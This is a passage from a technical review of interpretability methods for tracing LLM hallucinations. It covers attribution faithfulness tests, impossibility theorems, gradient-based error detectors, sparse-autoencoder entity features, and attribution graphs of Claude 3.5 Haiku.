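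Hu and colleagues found that hallucinated fragments generally depended more on the model's own earlier text and less on the documents. They suggest that the model hallucinates because it treats this content as connecting text, like "the" or "which". But the same pattern would appear if the detail was missing from the documents and the model had to get it elsewhere, so the pattern may be a result of the fabrication rather than its cause.

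On RAGTruth responses from two Llama models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the detector reached F1 scores of 0.77 and 0.82. An earlier method that combined the attributions of all tokens scored 0.74 and 0.76. It is unclear how much the attributions contribute, because the detector also reads the text and the study did not test it without them. The comparison with older methods may also be uneven. Hu and colleagues' recall rises when they make the detector more lenient, so it seems to measure how many sound responses the detector accepts. The figures for SelfCheckGPT, an older method that compares several sampled answers, are possible only if they measure how many hallucinations it catches. About 60 per cent of the 13B model's responses were sound, so accepting every response would give an F1 of 0.75.

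The evidence for the attributions themselves is better. In a test on 100 responses, adding the highest-scoring fragments first restored the model's output much faster than adding fragments in random order.

Weak attribution to a document is informative here because the answer should come from that document. If a summary gives a dose that doesn't depend on anything in the supplied leaflet, the model has probably departed from its source. The dose may still be correct, and strong attribution doesn't guarantee that an answer is true, as "Oliver Trump" shows.

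When a model answers from memory, the prompt contains only a cue, and the fact itself comes from the weights. Attribution to the prompt's words doesn't score the weights, though gradients with respect to them are also possible. We would expect weak attribution to "Brenda Johnston" if the model were guessing, since blocking an unknown subject hardly changes a model's answer. But a plain gradient would also be weak for a well-known fact whose probability is already at its maximum. Strong attribution to "Barack Obama" is equally compatible with the answers "Honolulu" and "Chicago".

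### Deleting high-scoring words

Researchers usually test whether attributions are faithful by deleting words and checking that the output changes more when the deleted words have high scores. This test favours methods that approximate the effect of removing a word. In the two-input example, deleting either input alone changes nothing, so the score of 0.5 that each receives from integrated gradients would seem wrong, although the scores correctly divide the total change between the inputs.

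Deletion also produces broken sentences, and a model may react to the damage and not to the missing information. A 2024 method by Zhao and Shan uses random masking in place of fixed deletions. It treats each word's score, between 0 and 1, as a probability. One version keeps each word with that probability, and otherwise replaces its vector with zeros, to see how well the high-scoring words preserve the output. The other removes each word with that probability, to see how much the output depends on them. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the output probabilities before and after masking, and $\Delta_0$ is the same distance for an input of all zeros, the scores are

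$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\,\Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}.$$

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show that these faithfulness scores reward methods just for assigning high attribution values. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, integrated gradients kept an average of 18 words and reached a Soft-NS of 0.089. Random attributions did better, at 0.132, but they kept an average of 80 words.

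Their correction, π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS, raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi.$$

Suppose one method gives two words scores of 0.64 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Both rank the words the same way, but the second method keeps one word on average and the first only 0.68. At $\pi=0.5$, raising the first method's scores to the power $\alpha=0.5$ gives 0.8 and 0.2, so the two methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve.

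Huang and Chan compared eight attribution methods with random scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using five sets of texts that included film reviews, yes-or-no questions and biographies. When the test kept high-scoring words, every method beat random scores on average in both models. When the test removed those words instead, the results were much worse. In one model, integrated gradients and random scores tied at 0.499. On short sentences from film reviews, random scores beat seven of the eight methods in one model and all eight in the other. Huang and Chan's method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average on removal in both models, though in one it led by only 0.520 to 0.517.

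The curves for those short sentences also show that the methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ is above about 0.5. Huang and Chan suggest that the model may need many words of context before any single word becomes useful, or that the attributions may rank the top few words wrongly. The second possibility would be a serious problem for anyone who uses an attribution map to identify the one or two words behind a fabrication. Masking with zeros still gives the model unnatural input, so a poor score isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

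### Randomised networks

Another way to test an explanation is to run the same method on a network that can't have learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity because they had not corrected for running many tests. The paper cites similar failures in work on neural networks, including a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that attribution maps for images can still look plausible after the network's weights are replaced with random ones.

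Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the input, so an image's outlines can appear in the map whatever the model's weights are. In text, a token with a large input vector can get a high score in the same way. A map that highlights the name in a question may therefore reflect only the name's vector, rather than anything the model learned.

The paper turns this check into a statistical test. Researchers first choose a measure of how good an explanation is. For attributions, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of interventions. They compute it for the trained network, giving $T_{\text{obs}}$, and for $B$ copies with random weights, giving $T_1,\dots,T_B$. The p-value is

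$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 random copies, $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, if none does as well as the trained network. If one does, $p$ is 2/21, or 0.095, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies the test to probes, not attributions, but its experiments show how much the test can matter. In one, probes on every layer of BERT classified the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words of a review already indicate its sentiment, and some of that information remains after passing through random layers. Without the control, a researcher might have attributed all of the probes' accuracy to BERT's training.

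Passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on what the network learned. Several incompatible explanations may pass it. The paper mentions work in which researchers altered an image to make the attribution map show almost anything they liked without changing the network's output.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more basic limit. Suppose someone wants to know how a model's output responds to one input near its present value, for example whether it rises or falls. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and also linear, which means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients qualifies, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the others. For any rule that uses only such scores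 to choose between two possible behaviours,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity here is the rule's lowest rate of correct decisions across models with one behaviour, and specificity is its lowest rate across models with the other. A coin flip gets 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

The reason is easiest to see with a single input. Completeness then requires the score to equal $f(x)-f(x')$, which reveals nothing about the slope at $x$. Take $x=1$ and a baseline of 0:

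| Model | Score | Effect of a slight increase in $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\min(1,\,2x)$ | 1 | None |
| $\max(1-2x,\,2x-1)$ | 0 | Output rises |
| $\min(4x,\,3-2x)$ | 1 | Output falls |

An input can have a high score when its effect is zero or negative, and a score of zero when its effect is strongly positive. For models with more inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues show that any behaviour near $x$ can occur with any score, because the model's behaviour closer to the baseline can offset its behaviour near $x$.

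The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary within some interval around its present value, and that the baseline gives some weight to values outside that interval. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near $x$ with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of moderate size. The proof is for continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values.

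Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem is not confined to worst-case models, which training might never produce. For the simple family $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that under mild conditions on the baseline the sign of the score disagrees with the slope at $x=1$ between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They also trained networks on five sets of tabular data and three of images, and found that integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Changing the baseline changed the results, and nothing indicated in advance which baseline to use. None of the networks was a language model, so it remains unknown how often the problem arises in language models.

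A better defence of integrated gradients is that the theorem concerns small changes near the input, while someone investigating a confabulation usually wants to know what would happen with another name or without a passage, which is a large change. If the baseline is the altered prompt, completeness guarantees that the attributions sum to the correct total effect, but not that they divide it correctly among the words. For very small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient succeeds where complete and linear methods can fail, so their result doesn't apply to all attribution methods.

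*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit, that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof checker Lean has verified the main proof. It assumes the "Rashomon property", roughly that equally good models can depend on the same inputs to different degrees. If two words always appear together in the training data, one model may learn to use the first and another the second, and no single ranking fits both. This matters less when explaining one fixed model, but it is a reason not to assume that a ranking found in Llama also holds for Qwen.

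Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs instead and comparing the outputs. They prove that this can detect whether an output depends on an input, provided that the output can't change arbitrarily fast. It can take many runs. In their example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1 per cent change in output more than 90 per cent of the time, without false alarms. A question such as "Where was Barack Obama born?" has only a few words worth replacing, so a researcher can test each one directly. For a prompt with a hundred retrieved passages, attributions can suggest which to remove first.

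## Gradients with respect to components and weights

The backward calculation that scores the words of a prompt passes through every layer, so it also gives gradients for the model's internal components. Researchers have used these gradients to estimate which components influenced an output and to detect hallucinations.

### Components and weights

Let $u$ be the vector that an attention head or feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, and $g$ the gradient of a chosen output number with respect to the residual stream at that point. Gradient times activation gives the component the score

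$$a(u)=g\cdot u.$$

Suppose the gradient is $g=(2,-1)$. A feed-forward layer that adds $(1,-0.5)$ scores 2.5, and a head that adds $(0.5,1)$ scores 0. The two vectors are equally long, but a small change in the direction of the second has almost no effect on the output number. Increasing the layer's output by 10 per cent should raise the number by about 0.25, and removing the layer's output should lower it by about 2.5.

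A related method, attribution patching, multiplies the gradient by the difference between a component's values on two prompts, such as one about Barack Obama and one about Brenda Johnston. The product estimates how the model's output would change if a researcher copied the component's value from one run into the other.

The gradient with respect to a weight measures how the output would change if the weight itself were slightly different. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, write the gradient for a weight matrix $W$ as

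$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\sum_i x_i^{\top}\delta_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector that enters the matrix at token $i$, $\delta_i$ is the error signal that comes back from later layers, and $L$ is the loss, the negative log-probability of some target text. A large gradient doesn't mean that the weight contributed much to the answer. A weight of zero contributes nothing, but its gradient can still be large.

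The error signal starts at the output, where each token's error is its predicted probability, with 1 subtracted if it is the target token. If a model gives "The" a probability of 0.7, "Unfortunately" 0.2 and "Sure" 0.1, and the target is "Sure", the errors are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9. A weight gradient therefore depends on both the model's hidden activity and its next-token probabilities.

### Grad Detect

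Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, use weight gradients to predict whether a model answers a question correctly. They follow each question with a fixed reply, either "Sure" or "Unfortunately", which the model did not write. The loss on a reply $r$ to a question $x$ is

$$L(x,r)=-\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\ln p(r_t\mid x,r_{<t}),$$

which is low if the model was likely to begin its answer that way. From this loss they compute gradients for one weight matrix in each layer, the down-projection, which turns the activity of the feed-forward neurons into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream.

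To interpret the gradients, they need labelled examples. The model answers a set of reference questions, and a second model labels each answer as correct, incorrect or not an answer. Averaging the gradients within each class gives a prototype $\bar g_c^{(l)}$ for class $c$ at layer $l$. For a new question with gradient $g^{(l)}$, they compute the cosine similarity to each prototype:

$$s^{(l,c)}=\frac{g^{(l)}\cdot\bar g_c^{(l)}}{\lVert g^{(l)}\rVert\,\lVert\bar g_c^{(l)}\rVert}.$$

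In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this reduces about 1.9 billion gradient values to 84 similarities. A small transformer then uses the similarities to predict the class. Kamat and colleagues found that accuracy varied by less than two percentage points depending on which fixed reply they used.

They tested eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Falcon3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families. The questions came from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, a science test called SciQ and PopQA, which covers less popular subjects. The AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was between 0.78 and 0.86. The accuracy in separating answers from abstentions was 94 to 99 per cent. On TriviaQA, they also compared the method with others at detecting incorrect answers:

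| Method | AUROC across the eleven models |
|---|---|
| Asking the model whether it is correct | 0.52–0.57 |
| Probe on the last layer's hidden states | 0.69–0.77 |
| Confidence | 0.73–0.79 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.74–0.81 |
| Grad Detect, last five layers | 0.80–0.85 |
| Grad Detect, all layers | 0.81–0.86 |

The comparison with a hidden-state probe is weak because Grad Detect used every layer, while the probe used only the last, and middle layers often work better for probes. Kamat and colleagues write that the probe beat all methods based on the model's output, but in their table it scores below plain confidence for every model. A fairer test would give the same small transformer the hidden states of all layers. Until someone runs that test, there is no good evidence that gradients contain more information about errors than hidden states do.

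The results also need repeating because accuracy on TruthfulQA was 0.3 or 0.4 points below accuracy on TriviaQA in all eleven models. Such a steady gap is hard to explain, since TruthfulQA has only 817 questions and chance alone should move each accuracy by about 1.5 points or more. The paper describes dividing the questions into a reference half and a training half, but doesn't describe a separate test set.

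The near-perfect detection of abstentions is less surprising, because many refusals open with recognisable words. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the first-token probabilities in the gradient determine how the reply begins. Kamat and colleagues did not compare their method with a classifier that uses only those probabilities.

They also report that the last five layers hold over 97 per cent of the useful signal, but they measured accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B it was 76.8 per cent with all layers, 75.7 with the last five and 74.6 with the first five. The first five and last five layers don't overlap, so they can each hold nearly all of the signal only if they hold much the same information. Guessing would get about half the answers right, so the last five layers keep 96 per cent of the improvement over guessing and the first five keep 92.

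The mathematics in *Backward Lens* suggests why almost any group of layers works. The residual stream carries the error signal from the output directly back to every layer, so gradients in the first layers also reflect the model's final probabilities. A useful gradient at layer 3 is therefore not evidence that layer 3 contributed to the error.

### What the fixed replies leave out

The main limitation of Grad Detect is that it computes gradients without using the model's answer. If a model with random sampling names KRAS G12C once and KRAS G12D the next time in response to the same question, both answers get the same score. The method measures the model's disposition towards a question, which can help decide when to look something up, but it cannot trace how the model came to write a particular falsehood. Part of what it detects may be that the question is hard or its subject obscure.

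A detector can instead compute the loss on the answer itself. In *AURORA*, Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2026) calculate how one training step towards a given answer would change the model's weights. They measure how unevenly the change falls across the rows and columns of each weight matrix, and how far it rotates the matrix's main directions. They hypothesize that a false answer fits poorly with what the weights already contain, so learning it would distort them more than learning a true one.

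When tested on the dataset used for training, AURORA did slightly worse on average than HARP, a detector based on hidden states, in all four models. AURORA's advantage was in transferring to other datasets. When the detectors were trained on HaluEval with Llama 3 8B, AURORA's balanced accuracy averaged 0.80 over four datasets, compared with 0.67 for HARP. But when they were trained on SQuAD with Qwen3-8B, HARP led by 0.90 to 0.85.

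Including the answer still doesn't show how a model came to generate it. Zhang and colleagues compared models of different sizes on one shared test set, so the models mostly processed answers they had not generated. The error signal is large at any token to which the model assigns low probability, so AURORA may partly measure how improbable an answer is under the model processing it.

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, did use each model's own answers. They reasoned that if training leaves the weights uncertain, a prediction is unreliable when small changes to the weights would alter it. With $g$ now the gradient of the answer's average token probability with respect to all the weights, and $C$ the covariance of the weights, the variance of the prediction is about

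$$g^{\top}Cg\approx\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2,$$

where the second step assumes that all weights are equally and independently uncertain, with variance $\sigma^2$. Averaged over four models, the squared length of the gradient predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.52 on TriviaQA and 0.55 on TruthfulQA.

Confident errors may be part of the reason, since the gradient of a probability is small for them too. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that factual errors need not coincide with uncertainty in the weights. This is compatible with Grad Detect's results, because Grad Detect uses labelled examples and cosine similarities, which depend only on the gradient's direction. Grünefeld and colleagues also trained a classifier on gradient lengths and output probabilities from three models. It did no better than chance on the fourth model, so a relationship found in one model may not hold in another.

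### Explaining a detector

Gradients with respect to components seem better suited to explanation because they score identifiable parts of the model. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) applied these gradients to an "observer", a model that reads text from another source. The observer reads a document and a continuation, and a linear probe on its hidden state at the final full stop predicts whether the document supports the continuation.

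Some of the texts were news articles to which a version of GPT-4.1 had added a sentence, either faithful to the article or containing an invented detail. Others were short stories by OpenAI's o4-mini. In one, Jack has been bald for ten years, and in the false ending he goes to the barber for a haircut. The probe reached F1 scores of 0.97 to 0.99 on the news and up to 0.84 on the stories. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that sentences written on request may contain patterns that make them easier to detect than natural errors.

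To find out which components produced the probe's score, they started from

$$s=w\cdot r_{t^*}+b,\qquad g_t=\frac{\partial s}{\partial r_t},\qquad a_t(u)=g_t\cdot u_t,$$

where $r_{t^*}$ is the hidden state at the full stop and $u_t$ is the output of a head or feed-forward layer at token $t$. They averaged $a_t$ over the tokens of the last sentence, then over the 100 examples with the highest scores in each dataset. For a probe at layer 10 of Gemma 2 9B, feed-forward layers 7 and 8 raised the score, with layer 8 contributing most, and layer 9 lowered it. The pattern was the same in all three datasets, and other feed-forward layers contributed almost nothing.

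O'Neill and colleagues call this late-layer activity, where "late" means just before the probe at the tenth layer. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, but those after the tenth cannot affect the probe.

The attention heads' scores fluctuated around zero without a consistent pattern. Attention must still matter, because only attention can bring the information that Jack is bald to the word "haircut". One likely reason the averages are low is that different heads do this in different texts, sometimes with opposite signs. The feed-forward scores may show where the observer converts the contradiction into a form the probe can detect, but not where the observer found it.

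These scores explain why the observer's probe flagged the sentence, not why o4-mini wrote it. o4-mini wrote it because it was prompted to write a contradiction, which no analysis of Gemma could have revealed. Different models can act as the observer, as Llama models did for Qwen's answers. Singh and Paudel (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, used seven open models to read existing text, and their AUROCs differed by only 0.023 even though the largest model had eighteen times as many parameters as the smallest. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that probes trained on one model also work on text from others.

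The distinction remains even when a model reads its own answer. The probe's score comes from the full stop, after the model has chosen "haircut", so nothing computed there can have influenced that choice. To explain the error, a researcher would have to go back to the token before "haircut" and take the gradient of the logit difference between "haircut" and the correct alternative there.

### A steering test on the writer

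O'Neill and colleagues did run one experiment on a model that was writing. They trained a probe on layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, scaled its weight vector to length 1, and added a multiple $\alpha$ of it to that layer once, as the model began to summarise a news article. They generated 128 summaries for each value of $\alpha$, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each contained a hallucination:

| Steering | Summaries with hallucinations | Repetition rate |
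|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=60$ | 86% | Below 5% |
| $\alpha=-60$ | 35% | 84% |

The direction clearly affects what the model writes. But the reduction in hallucinations came with a great deal of repetition, and a repetitive summary has less room for invented claims. O'Neill and colleagues also ran the Gemma 2 9B probe on a million passages of ordinary text, and the lowest-scoring passages were repetitive. The direction may therefore largely distinguish new content from repeated content, which often but not always matches the difference between unsupported and supported claims.

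The experiment also doesn't confirm the component scores, because those came from the 9B model and the steering used the 2B model. A direct test would remove the output of layer 8 in the 9B model and measure how far the probe's score fell.

### When the change is large

Without such a test, the scores are only estimates. Replacing a component's value $a$ with $a+\delta$ changes an output number $M$ by

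$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\dots,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Gradient times activation does the same when researchers use it to estimate the effect of removing a component, with $\delta=-a$. The neglected term shrinks with the square of the change, so it hardly matters for small changes, but removing a component entirely is not a small change.

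The estimate can be badly wrong for attention. Suppose a head gives a word an attention weight of 0.001. If the score that determines this weight rises by 7, the gradient estimate of the new weight is about 0.008, but the actual weight is 0.52. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general rule that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score has risen by about $\ln(1/\alpha)$, which is 6.9 here. *AtP* (2024) found that attribution patching missed many important components for this reason, especially the queries and keys from which a head computes its attention weights.

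*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reported that attribution patching's estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the measured effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) also compared estimated and measured effects, in models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one task, GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. One attention head had the seventh-largest measured effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th because it underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. The error came mainly from how later layers responded to the change, so examining the head alone would not have revealed it.

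Factual prompts gave the largest errors. For the five most important components, the estimates were wrong by an average of 42 to 69 per cent of the full range of true effects, depending on the model. These figures may be too pessimistic, because the measured effects may themselves be wrong. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the whole change, should come close to the true effect, but with ten points it still left errors of 32 to 64 per cent on the three models tested. A different correction gave nearly the same errors, so the two methods agree with each other but not with the measured effects.

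Zhang and Wang propose comparing the second-order term with the first-order estimate and distrusting the estimate when the ratio is above about 0.3. The ratio was 1.32 for the misranked head. This check takes one more backward pass. A researcher studying a single confabulation can often avoid the approximation. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward layers, so replacing each in turn takes 1,056 runs of the model. Gradients are more useful for its roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons, where they can narrow the search to a few candidates for direct testing.

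## Tracing the computation that chooses between answering and declining

Even a short list of candidate neurons may not explain much, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore looked for units that are easier to interpret, and have used them to study the choice between answering and declining, which comes before every confabulation.

### Sparse autoencoders

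A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Researchers call each direction a feature. For a hidden state $x$, one common design computes

$$z=xW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}},\qquad a_j=\begin{cases}z_j&\text{if }z_j>\theta_j\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad \hat x=\sum_j a_j d_j+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $a_j$ is its activation, and $\theta_j$ is a threshold below which the feature stays off. Training adjusts the weights, directions and thresholds to minimise

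$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\times(\text{number of active features}).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features. Suppose hidden states had two numbers and the list contained the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The hidden state $(3,4)$ can be written as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a lower penalty because it uses only one feature. Training with both terms over many texts tends to produce directions that match recurring patterns in the hidden states.

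Training uses no labels, unlike probe training. Researchers then work out what each feature represents, usually by reading the texts on which it is most active, so a feature's name is always an interpretation.

### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used published autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models to look for features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the model complete facts about each. They labeled a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. Ardoin and colleagues had sorted names by whether the entity exists, which is a poorer guide to what a model can recall. The new labels still contain some errors, since a model can guess a fact about someone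 it doesn't know.

At the last token of each name, the researchers recorded which features were active. If $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$ is the share of unknown names on which feature $j$ is active, and $f_j^{\text{known}}$ the share of known names, the separation score for unknown names is

$$s_j^{\text{unknown}}=f_j^{\text{unknown}}-f_j^{\text{known}}.$$

The score for known names is the same difference with its sign reversed. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four kinds of entity and chose the top one. A feature that scored 0.9 on films, songs and cities but 0.1 on players would therefore lose to one that scored 0.6 on all four. They also excluded features active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens.

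In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The best feature for known entities was active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the best feature for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-entity features were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

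The researchers also tested whether the features affect what the model does. Without that test, their findings would add little to the evidence that hidden states reflect familiarity.

### Steering towards refusal and invention

Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities and steered it by adding a multiple of one feature's direction to the hidden states at the end of the name and at the markers that close the user's turn. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost 100 per cent of the time for all four kinds of entity, and also made it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example the model invented facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, instead of declining to answer. The effects were similar but weaker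 in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

These pushes were very strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. Ten random features, added at the same layer and strength, served as a control to check that a push of this size doesn't cause refusals by itself.

Another of their experiments comes closer to showing what the unaltered model does. They edited every weight matrix that adds to the residual stream so that it could no longer add anything along the unknown-entity direction $d$. With $d$ scaled to length 1 and written as a row, the edit is

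$$W^{\text{new}}=W-Wd^{\top}d.$$

Refusals fell sharply. This is good evidence that the model normally uses something along this direction when it declines to answer, although the edit also removes part of any other signal that overlaps with the direction.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which has learned only to predict text, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that later training reused the base model's distinction between known and unknown names.

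The same study also linked these features to factual recall. The researchers copied internal values from a prompt about a known entity into a run on an unknown one and measured how much of the original prediction returned. This identified a few attention heads in the upper layers that move facts from the name to the end of the prompt. These heads paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it. The unknown-entity feature may therefore make recall less likely as well as refusal more likely, which would help explain why so little information about an unfamiliar subject reaches the end of a prompt. More attention to "Wilson Brown" still cannot retrieve a fact about him, because the model has none stored.

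### How an attribution graph works

A few features, even ones with strong effects, are only part of a computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to map the interactions among many features as a model answers a single prompt. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and represented each computation as an attribution graph.

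The researchers first built a replacement model from interpretable parts by training a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder predicts what the feed-forward layers will add to the hidden state, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state itself. Each feature in this transcoder takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

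The replacement is only approximate, so for each prompt the researchers add "error nodes" that supply the difference between its values and the real model's. The researchers keep Haiku's original attention and fix the attention patterns to those it produced on that prompt.

With those patterns fixed, along with the scaling that the model applies between layers, one feature's influence on another's input is linear. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined weight of the direct routes from $s$ to feature $t$, then the edge between them is

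$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

The input to $t$ is a constant plus the sum of all edges into it, including those from error nodes and prompt tokens. A positive edge promotes $t$ and a negative edge suppresses it. The complete graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output, then group features with similar roles by hand.

For example, when Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph contains a path from features for Dallas, through features for Texas, to features that promote "Austin". It also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model combines two steps of reasoning with a shortcut.

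The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features' activity in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Their technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph, so checking those effects does not test the hypothesis. They therefore treat changes in Haiku's output as the most important evidence.

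### Three names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Without the chat format, Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The most likely continuation is the name of a sport, but the model has no information about which one. In a chat, when a user asks which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it can't find a definitive record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from the first token of the apology. Sports features promoted the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. These features are typically active when the assistant corrects a question or says it lacks information. Much of their input came from features that are active in any chat, which suggests that declining is the default. They also received input from "unknown name" features, which in turn received input from the tokens of Batkin's name and from a general feature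 for first names. The model apparently treats a name as unfamiliar by default, until something overrides this.

When the user asks about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball". Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess, when the researchers activated the known-answer and known-entity features in the prompt about Batkin. When they suppressed the known-answer features in the prompt about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

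The study also includes an error that, unlike these two, occurred naturally. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by three other people. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less widely known researcher who co-wrote the study, it declined. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and none of the known-answer features were active for Batson. Strongly suppressing the known-answer features in the Karpathy prompt eventually made Haiku decline.

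The following made-up numbers show how the same circuit can produce all three responses. Suppose the "can't answer" features turn on when their total input is above zero:

| Input to "can't answer" from | Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan | Andrej Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat format | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unknown-name features | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Known-entity and known-answer features | 0 | −9 | −4 |
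| Total | 5 | −6 | −1 |
| Response | Declines | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly |

Karpathy's name produces less than half as much suppression as Jordan's, but still enough for the model to answer. If a researcher halved Karpathy's suppression to −2, the total would be 1 and the model would decline.

### Doubts about the circuit

Contrary to their expectations, Lindsey and colleagues found that activating the unknown-name features in the prompt about Jordan did not make Haiku decline, although a similar intervention had made Gemma refuse a question about a basketball star. One explanation consistent with the graph is that the known-answer features also suppress "can't answer" directly and may have kept it off. The researchers are more cautious. They note that most of their interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, and conclude that the circuit is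 only part of the mechanism.

Attention is one of the parts missing from the attribution graph, which treats attention patterns as given and so cannot show why a head attended to one name rather than another. In Gemma, the known-entity and unknown-entity features had changes in attention as one of their main effects. If something similar happens in Haiku, an attribution graph of the Batkin prompt would not show it.

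The examples are also selected. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as successes that capture a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their account of natural hallucination rests mainly on the Karpathy prompt, which is enough to show that misplaced familiarity can lead to a false answer, but not how often it does.

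The "can't answer" features also don't necessarily track what the model knows. An August 2025 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, reports that "I don't know" features became more active when Haiku played a preschool child, even though Haiku normally knows the answer to the question. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the model has any deeper awareness of its own knowledge or only makes a plausible guess, based on the name, about what it is likely to know.

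### Why it answered and why it named that paper

The circuit gives a good partial explanation of why Haiku answered the question about Karpathy. His name was familiar to the model, and this familiarity suppressed the features that would have made it decline. The mechanism depends on whether the person is familiar rather than whether the model can recall the requested fact, so it can fail when someone is famous but the detail is obscure.

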